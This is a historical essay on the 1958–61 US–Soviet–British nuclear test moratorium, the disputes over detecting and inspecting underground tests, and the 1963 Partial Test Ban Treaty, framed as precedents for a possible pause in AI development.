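# The 1958–61 nuclear test moratorium and the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as precedents for an AI pause

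## The testing pause of 1958–61: how it began, held and ended

From November 1958 to the end of August 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested no nuclear weapons. This was a moratorium, a suspension that rests on parallel public statements rather than a binding treaty, and it had no inspectors. People who propose an AI pause, an agreed halt or slowdown in developing the most capable AI systems, look back at it because rivals stopped testing weapons in the middle of an arms race, and because it then collapsed in two days.

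### Fallout and the quarrel in Washington

The pressure to stop testing came from fallout, the radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that later settles, often far away. On 28 February 1954 the United States fired a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. Its makers expected it to release as much energy as 8 million tons of TNT (8 megatons), but it released 15 megatons. A military study that May found dangerous contamination over about 5,000 square miles. Fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of one of them. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. They also cite a 2001 US government study, which tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s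 tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

A Soviet test of about 1.6 megatons in Kazakhstan in November 1955 dropped fallout on western Siberia and sent debris as far as Japan (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005, *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya*). Soviet leaders moved their largest tests to the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya.

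President Eisenhower wanted to stop nuclear testing, largely to protect his country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran American testing, opposed a halt. So did senior Pentagon officials and the physicist Edward Teller of the Livermore weapons laboratory. They held that the country needed tests to stay ahead. Eisenhower did not like to overrule the AEC, and the question went unresolved for four years.

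A second scientific opinion helped to shift it. Eisenhower brought more scientists into the White House after the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, and in March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that the United States could expect to lead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year. A halt would therefore freeze an American advantage. The Pentagon accepted that the United States would lead but still opposed a halt. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) quotes a memorandum in which Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, conceded that further testing would probably narrow the gap but warned that stopping would force the United States to abandon some of its programs. Eisenhower had a different concern by August, when he told Strauss that the trouble with the AEC's position was that "it offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite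 future".

### From the Soviet halt to the last shots

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government became the first to announce that it had stopped testing. It called on the United States and Britain to do the same and reserved the right to resume if they did not. It had just finished a large test series and the Americans were about to begin one, so for some months it would give up little by stopping. Eisenhower pointed this out in an irritated reply to the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev.

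The Soviet Union's reasons for wanting a freeze while it was behind are less obvious, and McDonnell calls them puzzling. State Department analysts guessed at the time that Moscow saw a test ban as an easy way to keep more countries from getting the bomb, and as an excuse for refusing nuclear weapons to China.

Eisenhower went ahead with the American series, Hardtack I, but told the AEC to add more tests in case a pause followed. That summer scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect violations of a ban. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for one year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same and talks on a permanent ban opened on that date.

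All three countries then hurried to test in September and October. The United States ran a second series, Hardtack II, in Nevada and stopped on 30 October. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in the two months. Talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, as planned, and the Soviet Union tested again on 1 and 3 November.

McDonnell describes these last two shots as technical breaches. Eisenhower overlooked them, partly because he hoped the Soviets would now stop and partly because he thought the rush before the deadline had involved "more testing than thinking". The shots may not have been breaches, since Khrushchev had agreed to the date for talks but not to a moratorium, as the weapons scientist John Foster notes in the foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), a history published by the US Department of Energy. The pause began because no third November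 test followed and because Eisenhower overlooked the first two.

### The terms

Western governments had now entered into the kind of arrangement they had earlier dismissed. In *Statement by the Prime Minister*, the Australian prime minister, Robert Menzies, recalled their position that unilateral declarations were valueless without a system of inspection. No signed text defined a nuclear test or obliged anyone to give notice before resuming. The American offer ran for a year, and Eisenhower said he might renew it from year to year if negotiations made progress.

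Near the end of the first year, both governments extended their suspensions, but on different terms. On 26 August 1959 the State Department extended the American suspension to the end of December. Two days later the Soviet government promised not to test for as long as the United States and Britain refrained.

By that autumn the Pentagon wanted to resume testing, and even State Department officials had begun to worry about an indefinite halt that nobody could verify. But resuming would have been awkward for Eisenhower, who had just been on a goodwill tour and had a summit and a visit to Russia ahead. On 29 December he compromised. The moratorium would expire on the 31st, and the United States would then be free to test but would continue to refrain.

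The pause continued in practice, but for the United States it was now a policy rather than a fixed-term promise, and the president could reverse it without breaking his word. The Soviet pledge of August still stood, so by its own statement Moscow could resume testing only if the West did so first.

Negotiators came close to a limited agreement in the spring of 1960, but the summit that was meant to settle it collapsed because the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Eisenhower left the moratorium to his successor. John F. Kennedy, then a candidate, had promised in a March letter to Eisenhower that he would carry out in good faith any extension Eisenhower made.

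### What went on during the pause

France had not promised to stop testing. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and had carried out four tests by the end of April 1961. Neither superpower responded with tests of its own, but one member of the Western alliance was now testing while the Soviet Union was not.

American laboratories did not quite stop either. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) gives an insider account from Los Alamos, the older of the two weapons laboratories. A nuclear bomb uses chemical explosive to compress its uranium or plutonium. If an accident sets off that explosive at a single point, the bomb should produce no nuclear yield. In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers reported that the outcome seemed to depend on exactly where the detonation started. Their report raised doubts about four weapon systems that had become operational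 in 1958. The usual remedy was to redesign the weapon and test it, but the moratorium ruled out the test.

The laboratory got around this by firing the explosive with much less nuclear material than a bomb needs. The first shot in a series used too little for any chain reaction. Each later shot used slightly more, until instruments picked up the first signs of a reaction. The designers could then work out how the full weapon would behave. The AEC promised Eisenhower that the nuclear energy released by any shot would not exceed the energy of one pound of high explosive. He approved, and Los Alamos received a message dated 31 December 1959 stating that an experiment of this type was "not a nuclear weapon test".

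The first shot followed on 12 January 1960. Los Alamos carried out 35 underground, and Livermore carried out fewer, in Nevada. The largest at Los Alamos, in June 1961, released energy equivalent to four-tenths of a pound of explosive. The government did not announce the shots, though it kept a statement ready in case it had to.

Whether this was cheating depends on what counts as a nuclear explosion, which nobody had defined. Thorn and Westervelt say that when the moratorium began, nobody had discussed such small experiments or set a policy on them. They argue that a nuclear explosion should release at least as much energy, gram for gram, as ordinary explosive, and that these shots fell far short of that. McDonnell thinks the experiments at least violated the spirit of the pause, and is unsure whether their purpose was safety or research into hiding tests. Thorn and Westervelt, Los Alamos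 insiders with an obvious interest in the question, point to safety, plus a few shots to measure how the metals behave under compression. But the United States had set its own limit in secret, and could change it the same way. The Office of the Historian's *August 1961*, a list of declassified documents, records that on 7 August Kennedy approved laboratory experiments of up to one ton, some two thousand times the old limit.

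In other respects the American testing organization declined. Crews dismantled most of what they had built in Nevada and the Pacific, and within a year much of the testing staff at Los Alamos had moved to other work. From June 1960 to early 1961, the Nevada site's only readiness funding was for research on detecting underground explosions. In January 1961 an AEC official asked the site to plan for about six shots at three to six months' notice, but to avoid giving the impression that testing was about to resume.

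Soviet preparations went further. *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing*, an American intelligence estimate of 7 September 1961, dated the decision to test to late July but judged that work at the test sites had been under way for many months as a contingency. The State Department's Office of the Historian has since published the estimate.

Throughout the pause, American officials could not tell whether the Soviet Union was testing in secret. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, told Kennedy in April 1961 that catching a small test would be a "matter of luck". According to an estimate from the same month, secret tests were unlikely because exposure would have done Moscow too much harm. Still, in May a White House aide, Robert Komer, wrote that the military case for resuming tests rested less on what the United States would learn than on the growing risk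 that the Soviets were already testing.

The Soviet Union probably did not test secretly during the pause. In 1996 the Russian government published a list of 715 Soviet tests. A year-by-year tally at the Nuclear Weapon Archive shows none in 1959 or 1960, and *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (Cortright, 2025) places all 59 tests of 1961 after the public resumption. However, the Natural Resources Defense Council's compendium *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* explains that Russia leaves out experiments of about one ton or less unless they were safety tests or failures, so small Soviet counterparts to the Los Alamos shots could be missing. The list is also the Russian government's account of its own side's conduct, though Russia had little apparent reason in 1996 to hide a few kilotons from 1960.

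### The summer of 1961

Kennedy reopened the Geneva talks in March 1961, but they made no progress. When he met Khrushchev in Vienna in early June, Khrushchev renewed his threat to shut the Western powers out of West Berlin, their enclave inside East Germany, and refused to change his position on inspections. Back in Washington, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the question was now how to break off the talks so that the Soviets would seem responsible.

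He also asked whether the country needed to test. A panel under the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky gave him its preliminary findings on 21 July. According to the Office of the Historian's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, a reasonable delay would not be critical for any of the tests under discussion. If neither side tested, the United States would keep some of its lead "for some time". If the Soviet Union tested secretly and extensively while the United States abstained, it could pull ahead in as little as three to four years. The panel did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested secretly.

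Anyone could find support for their position in the report. The Joint Chiefs of Staff attacked it, and Harold Brown, writing for the Pentagon, wanted underground tests as soon as they were "politically expedient". At the end of July, Kennedy decided to prepare for tests, which would take place no earlier than 1962, and to try diplomacy once more. In early August he told his advisers that the United States should clearly resume testing fairly soon, but that opinion at the United Nations was a serious problem. On 13 August East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall.

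The Soviet announcement came at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August, when it was already the 31st in Moscow. An *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian records that American intelligence had picked it up in advance. The White House condemned the announcement by about 9 p.m. The first Soviet test followed on 1 September. Kennedy ordered underground testing on 5 September, and on the 15th the United States fired a 2.6-kiloton shot in Nevada. The series that began with this shot had little scientific value because crews had assembled it at short notice with poor instruments. The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

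On 30 October the Soviet Union dropped a bomb over Novaya Zemlya that remains the largest ever exploded. The Russian figure for its yield is 50 megatons, while Khalturin and colleagues give 58 and Foster, in his 1985 foreword to Ogle, gives 63. Foster also counted 45 Soviet shots in 65 days. The current count is 59 Soviet tests in 1961 and 79 in 1962. The United States carried out 10 underground tests in Nevada in 1961, and the two countries together tested more than 200 weapons over the two years. NRDC estimates that the Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962 released 220 megatons, or 77 percent of the total energy from all Soviet tests between 1949 and 1990.

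### Why it collapsed

Khrushchev blamed the Berlin crisis for the Soviet return to testing. On 9 September he said that Western threats of war over a German peace treaty had left him no choice, according to *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests* in the press digest Real Time 1960s. The crisis explains the timing rather well. American analysts thought that the Soviets had tried other displays of force that summer, including a halt to troop reductions and a bigger defense budget, and had turned to testing when these failed to move the West. But if site preparations had gone on for many months, they began before the worst of the crisis, and a series of 59 tests could not have been improvised in August.

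Military pressure explains more of the Soviet decision to resume testing. Khrushchev said his commanders were pressing for tests, and the September 1961 estimate lists what they would have wanted: very large bombs, lighter ones, and above all warheads for shooting down missiles. The later record fits that guess, as NRDC identifies five Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962, four of them in space, as probable trials for missile defense.

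The American lead is better treated as part of this explanation than as a separate one. A freeze keeps the weaker side behind, and the Panofsky panel reported that the state of Soviet weapons gave Moscow a strong incentive to test. But the United States was already ahead in 1958, when Moscow proposed the freeze. The difference by 1961 was that Soviet engineers had three years' worth of new designs they could not test.

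McDonnell, by contrast, finds that cooperation between rivals lasts when neither expects to gain on the other, leaders think in decades and cheating is hard to hide. He argues that all three conditions weakened after 1958. His argument is persuasive about Washington, where fear of secret tests steadily wore down support for the pause. It explains less about the decision that ended the pause, which the Soviet government made for its own reasons.

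The lack of a binding commitment left little to stop a government that wanted to test, though it gave none a motive to do so. Moscow dropped its 1959 pledge even though neither the United States nor Britain had tested, so the pledge was still in force unless Moscow counted the French tests against the whole alliance. A treaty would not have stopped a determined government either, but it could have required formal withdrawal and a longer period of notice than the roughly two days the world got.

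For a while, both governments held back because whichever resumed testing first would be blamed. In the spring of 1961, by the American estimate, Soviet leaders were probably waiting for the United States to resume and take the blame, while Kennedy's advisers came to hope that the Soviets would go first. By late July the Soviets had decided not to wait. They announced that they would resume testing two days before a conference of non-aligned countries in Belgrade, probably to avoid having to defy a resolution against testing if the conference passed one. In *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency*, Edward Murrow reported to Kennedy on 1 September that press reaction around the world was critical of the Soviet decision. The tests continued into 1962.

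## The dispute over detecting and inspecting underground tests, 1958–63

During the moratorium, and for almost two years after it collapsed, the three governments tried to negotiate a comprehensive test ban, a treaty against nuclear explosions in every environment. They could not agree on verification, meaning how each side would check that the others were complying, and their disagreement was almost entirely about underground tests.

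### Detecting a bomb and identifying one

An explosion in the open air is hard to hide because it produces sound waves, a radio pulse and a cloud of radioactive debris. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written by Herbert Scoville for the CIA, describes how useful scientists in 1958 thought each signal was for detection. Listening posts could locate a one-kiloton explosion (1,000 tons of TNT) by its sound up to an altitude of 30 kilometres, perhaps 50. Air samples collected by aircraft two to five days later could closely establish when and where the explosion happened. Meteors can sound like bombs, and at long range lightning resembles a bomb's radio pulse, but combining the methods helped make up for the weaknesses of each. In the ocean, sound from even a small blast carries 10,000 kilometres. Nobody had much experience of tests in space, though satellites with radiation detectors looked promising.

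The ground traps the debris from a deep underground explosion. Only seismic waves escape, and earthquakes produce those too. A seismograph, which records ground movement, can therefore detect an event without identifying it as a bomb or an earthquake. In *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, James Lay had already passed on an American estimate that stations outside the Soviet Union would almost certainly detect a 10-kiloton underground explosion but could not identify it.

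In 1958 scientists accepted one way of telling underground explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake the rock slips, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. A clear downward first movement would rule out an explosion. Upward movement at every station would not prove that there had been an explosion, since the stations might have missed an earthquake's downward signals. With small events, the first movement was often lost in background noise.

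### The Conference of Experts

Scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to design a monitoring system. They had data from only one contained underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957, and how far away it had been detected was in dispute. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that the AEC first announced that seismographs had detected Rainier no more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away. After other scientists protested, the AEC raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on an Alaskan record that contained many other wiggles of about the same size.

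The system was to consist of monitoring stations, called control posts, equipped with seismographs and other instruments. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, offered a compromise that raised the threshold to five kilotons, and the conference settled on 160 to 170 posts on land and about 10 ships.

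The experts said that this network would detect and identify explosions in the air down to one kiloton. Underground, they expected it to identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more, which in practice meant recognizing nine in ten earthquakes as earthquakes. The other 20 to 100 events a year would stay suspicious until inspectors visited the site. During an on-site inspection, they would search the area for fresh tunnels, excavations or signs of instruments, and might have to drill hundreds of feet to bring up radioactive rock.

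The report did not settle who would work at the posts or who would decide whether to inspect. Western delegates wanted inspectors to visit the site of every unidentified event. The Soviet side wanted the control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

Many American delegates had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a weak system so it could test in secret. Scoville came away believing the opposite. The Soviet scientists had pressed for a network that could detect explosions as small as one kiloton, while the West suggested five. The Soviets resisted foreign observers, flights over their territory and free movement inside it, but had made concessions on all three by the end.

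### Hardtack II and the big hole

The agreement lasted about four months. In October 1958 the United States fired several underground shots in its Hardtack II series, and American seismologists concluded that they produced weaker signals than Rainier had suggested. Because small earthquakes far outnumber large ones, a modest error in signal strength greatly changes the number of earthquakes that resemble a bomb. According to McDonnell, the White House science adviser, James Killian, told Eisenhower in early January 1959 that the network's limit was nearer 20 kilotons than five. American diplomats told Moscow that month. Dulles expected the Soviets to see it as a breach of faith.

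Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the true figure at roughly zero. Romney had assumed that about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur worldwide each year, but seismologists now count about 7,500. He also underestimated what the proposed network could do. Burr and Montford add that Soviet scientists had rightly challenged the American earthquake counts, and that Air Force secrecy kept the error hidden for several years.

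When the two sides' scientists met again in late 1959, they derived different formulas from the same explosions. The Americans related magnitude *M* to yield *Y*, the energy of the explosion in kilotons, by *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*. The Soviets preferred *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. For one kiloton, the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2, so a one-kiloton test would have to be distinguished from 25,000 earthquakes a year by the American count and 3,000 by the Soviet one. Barth points out in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although he found no sign that either delegation argued in bad faith. A formula that seismologists later adopted for the Nevada site gives 3.92 for one kiloton, about halfway between the two estimates.

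The Americans also brought a theory that a country could hide a test by firing the bomb in a large underground cavity, which would make the seismic signal much weaker. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, had worked out this method, known as decoupling. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes and permanently deforms it. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less energy leaves as seismic waves. Latter thought the signal could shrink by a factor of up to 300. A panel under Lloyd Berkner, which Killian had appointed to look for improvements in detection, thought a factor of ten was more likely.

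George Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor, used a factor of 200 when he briefed Eisenhower in July 1959, which would make a 100-kiloton bomb look like a half-kiloton one. He believed that about 1,715 Soviet earthquakes a year were of that size. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible.

The physicist Robert Bacher told senior officials that month that a 10-kiloton shot would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres. He estimated that the hole would cost $2 million to $4 million but doubted that it was practical. A sphere of that volume is about 124 metres across. If volume grows in proportion to yield, the 100-kiloton shot would need ten million cubic metres, a sphere about 267 metres across, and the cheater would have to dig it and dispose of the rock without anyone noticing.

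Much of the new pessimism came from two assumptions that Kistiakowsky identifies in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*: that a cheater could reduce a test's seismic signal by a factor of ten through decoupling, and that on-site inspections would rarely succeed. Without those assumptions, and with better instruments, the outlook was much the same as in the experts' 1958 assessment.

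Decoupling offended the Soviet delegation, who asked why a country that wanted a treaty was paying people to invent ways around it. But Hans Bethe, who wanted a ban, defended the theory alongside Latter, who did not. Soviet scientists first argued that a cavity would make no difference or might even strengthen the signal. They eventually accepted the theory but doubted that anyone could put it into practice. Small chemical explosions in cavities, first British and then American, supported the theory, though they reduced the signal by a factor of less than 300. In 1962 American planners budgeted a year and $3.2 million for a cavity to hold a shot of just 100 tons, but by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to dig it.

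### Project Vela

The Berkner panel also recommended improvements to the system. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* calls for about 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10, unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions, and a large research programme, which became Project Vela. Joint research with Moscow was harder to arrange. *Memorandum for the Record by Kistiakowsky* noted in 1960 that Soviet delegates refused to include decoupled or very small nuclear shots, partly because they suspected a cover for weapons work.

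By the summer of 1962 Vela had removed much of the earthquake problem. Earlier American estimates, extrapolated from the records of 1932 and 1936, put the number of shallow earthquakes in the Soviet Union at 100 a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above magnitude 4. Better data lowered these figures to about 40 and 170. Seismometers in deep boreholes picked out signals five to ten times more clearly. Stations thousands of kilometres away recorded a French underground test in Algeria. American officials came to expect only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75 on Soviet territory.

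In December 1961 the United States fired Gnome, a three-kiloton shot in New Mexico salt. It produced a stronger signal than a five-kiloton shot in Nevada had, which was encouraging for detection, but seismologists estimated its depth at 130 kilometres when it was actually about 350 metres. Their error in locating it was also large enough to leave the explosion outside the area that Soviet proposals would have opened to inspectors, so under those rules it would have been taken for an earthquake.

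When the Pentagon published the first Vela findings in July 1962, the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, told reporters in Geneva that stations inside the Soviet Union might no longer be necessary. According to the Office of the Historian, Washington corrected him the same day. Soviet diplomats argued that the findings made inspections unnecessary as well.

In 1963, too late for these talks, seismologists began to publish on a better way to tell bombs from earthquakes. Earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions do, relative to the waves they send through the earth's interior. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard Washington wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network.

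### From a veto to a number

The diplomatic talks opened in October 1958, and the Soviet Union at first insisted on what amounted to a veto over inspections. Khrushchev gave up this demand in May 1959. He wrote to Eisenhower that the parties could agree on a fixed number of visits a year, which inspectors could then make without a vote. "No large number would be necessary," he thought, because the mere possibility of a visit would have a sobering effect. American officials were then discussing 100 visits a year.

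In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban tests in the air and under water, but only those underground tests that produced a seismic signal of magnitude 4.75 or more, then thought to mean about 20 kilotons. Moscow accepted in March, provided that both sides also refrained from smaller tests while they studied detection together. Eisenhower agreed to a short moratorium on the smaller tests, which lasted one year according to Burr and Montford and two according to McDonnell. Neither side knew then that magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the later Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where the rock carries signals better. The threshold would therefore have allowed larger tests in Nevada than in Kazakhstan.

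Khrushchev would discuss the number of inspections only at the May 1960 summit, which collapsed over the U-2 incident. In July the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year. The United States and Britain wanted 20, about a fifth of the unidentified events they expected above the threshold.

In 1961, Kennedy's negotiators lowered the Western figure to a range of 12 to 20 inspections, depending on the number of suspicious events. In November, after the moratorium had collapsed, Moscow withdrew its offer of inspections and proposed relying on national means, meaning each country's own monitoring from outside the other's territory.

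The two sides took up inspections again after the Cuban missile crisis, in part because of a misunderstanding. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three. He said Dean had told the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov on 30 October that Washington would settle for two to four. Dean denied it, and his interpreter backed him. Khrushchev thought he had met the American terms, but then learned that the Americans wanted 8 to 10.

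Officials met in New York in January 1963 to close the gap over the number of annual on-site inspections. Washington's last figure was seven, though Kennedy had privately authorized William Foster, his arms control chief, to settle at five. The Soviet side would not go above three, and in March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one". Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that neither seven nor three came from a seismologist, and that each reflected how much doubt a government would accept.

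The same two numbers came up in a separate argument over sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which American and Soviet scientists had suggested at a conference in London in 1962. The Soviets offered to host three and the Americans asked for seven. Moscow hoped that the boxes would replace inspectors, but Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, replied in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* that they could only reduce the number of inspections. He later advised Kennedy that the stations added so little that the United States could accept three or drop them.

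### What the numbers would have bought

Suppose that 100 events a year remain unidentified, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors pick events at random and always recognize a bomb. With 20 inspections, each test has an 80 percent chance of escaping a visit. The chance that all five escape is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so inspectors have about a 67 percent chance of catching at least one. The other columns change one assumption at a time.

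| Inspections a year | 100 unidentified events | 100 events, half of inspections fail | 15 unidentified events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 41% | 100% |
| 7 | 30% | 16% | 96% |
| 3 | 14% | 7% | 67% |

(The method treats the five chances as independent. Exact figures are slightly higher, and for three inspections among 15 events the chance is 74 percent.)

Three inspections among 15 events are at least as useful as 20 among 100. If Vela's counts were right, the Soviet offer of 1963 gave about as much protection against tests above magnitude 4.75 as the American demand of 1960 would have given on the old counts. This does not hold for smaller or decoupled tests, which would have to be distinguished from many more earthquakes, and by 1962 the United States had dropped the threshold and wanted to ban those too. Harold Brown, who advised the American delegation, wrote in December 1959 that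 inspections had a very small chance of success. But inspectors would not have chosen events at random. The statistician John Tukey was working on how to select them, and intelligence reports of digging or unusual traffic could have helped inspectors pick the right ones.

### How much doubt to accept

American officials wanted inspections mainly to deter cheating. Christian Herter, who followed Dulles as secretary of state, said in March 1959 that if Moscow dropped the veto, the United States would have to accept an "imperfect" system. He explained that Eisenhower wanted only a reasonable level of deterrence. A government thinking of cheating would have to weigh even a modest chance of exposure against what it could learn from a few small explosions. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, told colleagues in April 1963 that the United States ran a greater risk without a ban than with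 one.

Teller dismissed this, writing that in a contest with the police "the bootlegger has a great advantage". Conservative senators wanted a system without gaps, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that a ban with no threshold invited cheating. A Pentagon panel supported these concerns in 1962, when it reported that tests too small for the proposed system to detect would still let Soviet scientists study most of the important principles of weapon design. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting With President Kennedy*, one participant warns that secret tests would keep a cheater's laboratories lively, and that the advantage would grow if the cheater then suddenly abandoned the treaty. But none of the proposed systems could provide near certainty of detection, and some of those who demanded it, including Teller, wanted testing to continue in any case.

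Eisenhower and his advisers also valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society, which made it harder to persuade the Soviets to accept it as a means of detecting tests. The Geneva plan would have put 15 to 20 posts in the Soviet Union with at least 30 staff each, or some 450 to 600 people, though the share who would be foreign was unsettled. When Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the scientists who favored inspection were trying to introduce spies, he was exaggerating a purpose that American officials had discussed among themselves. A few months earlier the KGB had caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had passed Soviet military secrets to the West. Khrushchev gave a further reason in his memoirs: inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which even an honest inspector who saw no bomb test could have reported.

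Agreeing on the number of inspections might not have been enough to secure a comprehensive ban. The gap had narrowed to two a year, between Kennedy's private figure of five and Khrushchev's three. Wiesner suggested to Kennedy that they could bridge it with a quota spread over several years. For instance, 10 inspections with no more than three in any one year would have kept within Khrushchev's annual limit. But Kennedy's five depended on agreement about how inspections would work, which the negotiators had not reached. Burr and Montford think that other problems would have stopped a treaty even if the two sides had settled the number. Richards and Zavales doubt that two-thirds of the Senate would have approved a comprehensive ban, as ratification required, whatever the number.

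The number of inspections was probably not the main obstacle by 1963. A Soviet government that regarded inspectors as spies had little reason to accept five inspections instead of three, and American opponents who thought 20 were inadequate would not have been satisfied with five. When Western negotiators raised a comprehensive ban in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and offered safeguards against espionage, Khrushchev compared them to a cat promising not to eat mice. He also withdrew the Soviet offer of three inspections, and the talks turned to a treaty that excluded underground tests.

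## The 1963 treaty: what it banned and what followed

The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows underground tests unless they spread debris across a border. The idea of a partial ban was more than four years old by then, and each side had rejected at least one version.

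### The rejected versions

John McCone, who had replaced Strauss at the AEC, pressed for a partial ban in January 1959, after new seismic data made underground tests look much harder to police. His plan would stop atmospheric tests but allow underground ones until scientists had solved the verification problem. Burr and Montford recount that Dulles thought this politically impossible, because Moscow could break off the talks and leave Washington with the blame. In March the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, objected that any country that wanted a bomb could use the loophole for underground tests. But the Soviet veto over inspections was still blocking a full ban, and on 13 April Eisenhower, with Macmillan's support, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests up to an altitude of 50 kilometres, to be widened later. The Soviet Union held out for a comprehensive ban.

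Kennedy and Macmillan tried again on 3 September 1961, two days after Soviet testing resumed, proposing an atmospheric test ban that each country would monitor with its own instruments. Khrushchev refused on 9 September. In November the Soviet Union countered with a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, also monitored by each country's own means, plus an indefinite moratorium on underground tests while the parties worked out a control system. The Western governments, which had just seen one uninspected moratorium collapse, rejected the offer.

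On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties, a comprehensive test ban and, as a fallback, a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Soviets quickly rejected both. Burr and Montford attribute this to Soviet dislike of foreign inspectors and control posts, but that explains the rejection of the comprehensive ban better than that of the limited one, which had little need of inspectors or control posts. Khrushchev suggested pairing the limited ban with a five-year moratorium on underground tests. Kennedy replied, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, that he could not justify sending the Senate a treaty that would lapse if the two sides failed to agree on underground testing. Washington and Moscow could now both accept a ban in the three environments, but they disagreed about whether underground tests would stay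 legal.

### Why both sides accepted it in 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener on an agreement. They first sought a comprehensive ban, but the talks on inspections had failed by March 1963. Secret letters between the two leaders and Macmillan kept the discussion going, as did Norman Cousins, an American editor who met Khrushchev privately several times.

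On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy called for an easing of the Cold War and announced new talks in Moscow. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July, in East Berlin, he endorsed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He now wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact to go with it, but he dropped his demand for a moratorium on underground tests, and that concession made the treaty possible.

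The United States had less to give up. McNamara had told Kennedy in 1962 that an atmospheric ban would let the country keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. When Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, questioned the ban on 9 July 1963, Kennedy replied that it was to America's advantage and the matter was settled. Both countries had also just finished very large test series, so they gave up less by halting atmospheric tests than they would have in 1961.

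Fear that more countries would acquire nuclear weapons also helped bring the two sides together, though less than the public statements suggest. In March Kennedy had warned of a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. His main worry was China, while Moscow's was West Germany. Averell Harriman, his negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate Beijing. But when Harriman sounded him out about joint action against the Chinese weapons programme, Khrushchev avoided the question and said that the Chinese would be more restrained once they had a bomb. A partial ban would also do little to stop new nuclear states, because they could test underground at greater expense. Some of Kennedy's advisers knew this but "believed it was worth a try".

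The Moscow talks opened on 15 July. After Khrushchev dismissed a comprehensive ban, Harriman, Britain's Lord Hailsham and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed on a text within days. The non-aggression pact was only mentioned in the communiqué.

### The terms

Article I commits each party "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" any nuclear explosion in the three environments at any place it controls (official British text, FCDO 1964). This covers civil explosions as well as weapon tests. The AEC had hoped to dig canals with nuclear explosives, and the Americans came to Moscow with an article that would have allowed it. Khrushchev thought world opinion would not understand, and the negotiators dropped the article.

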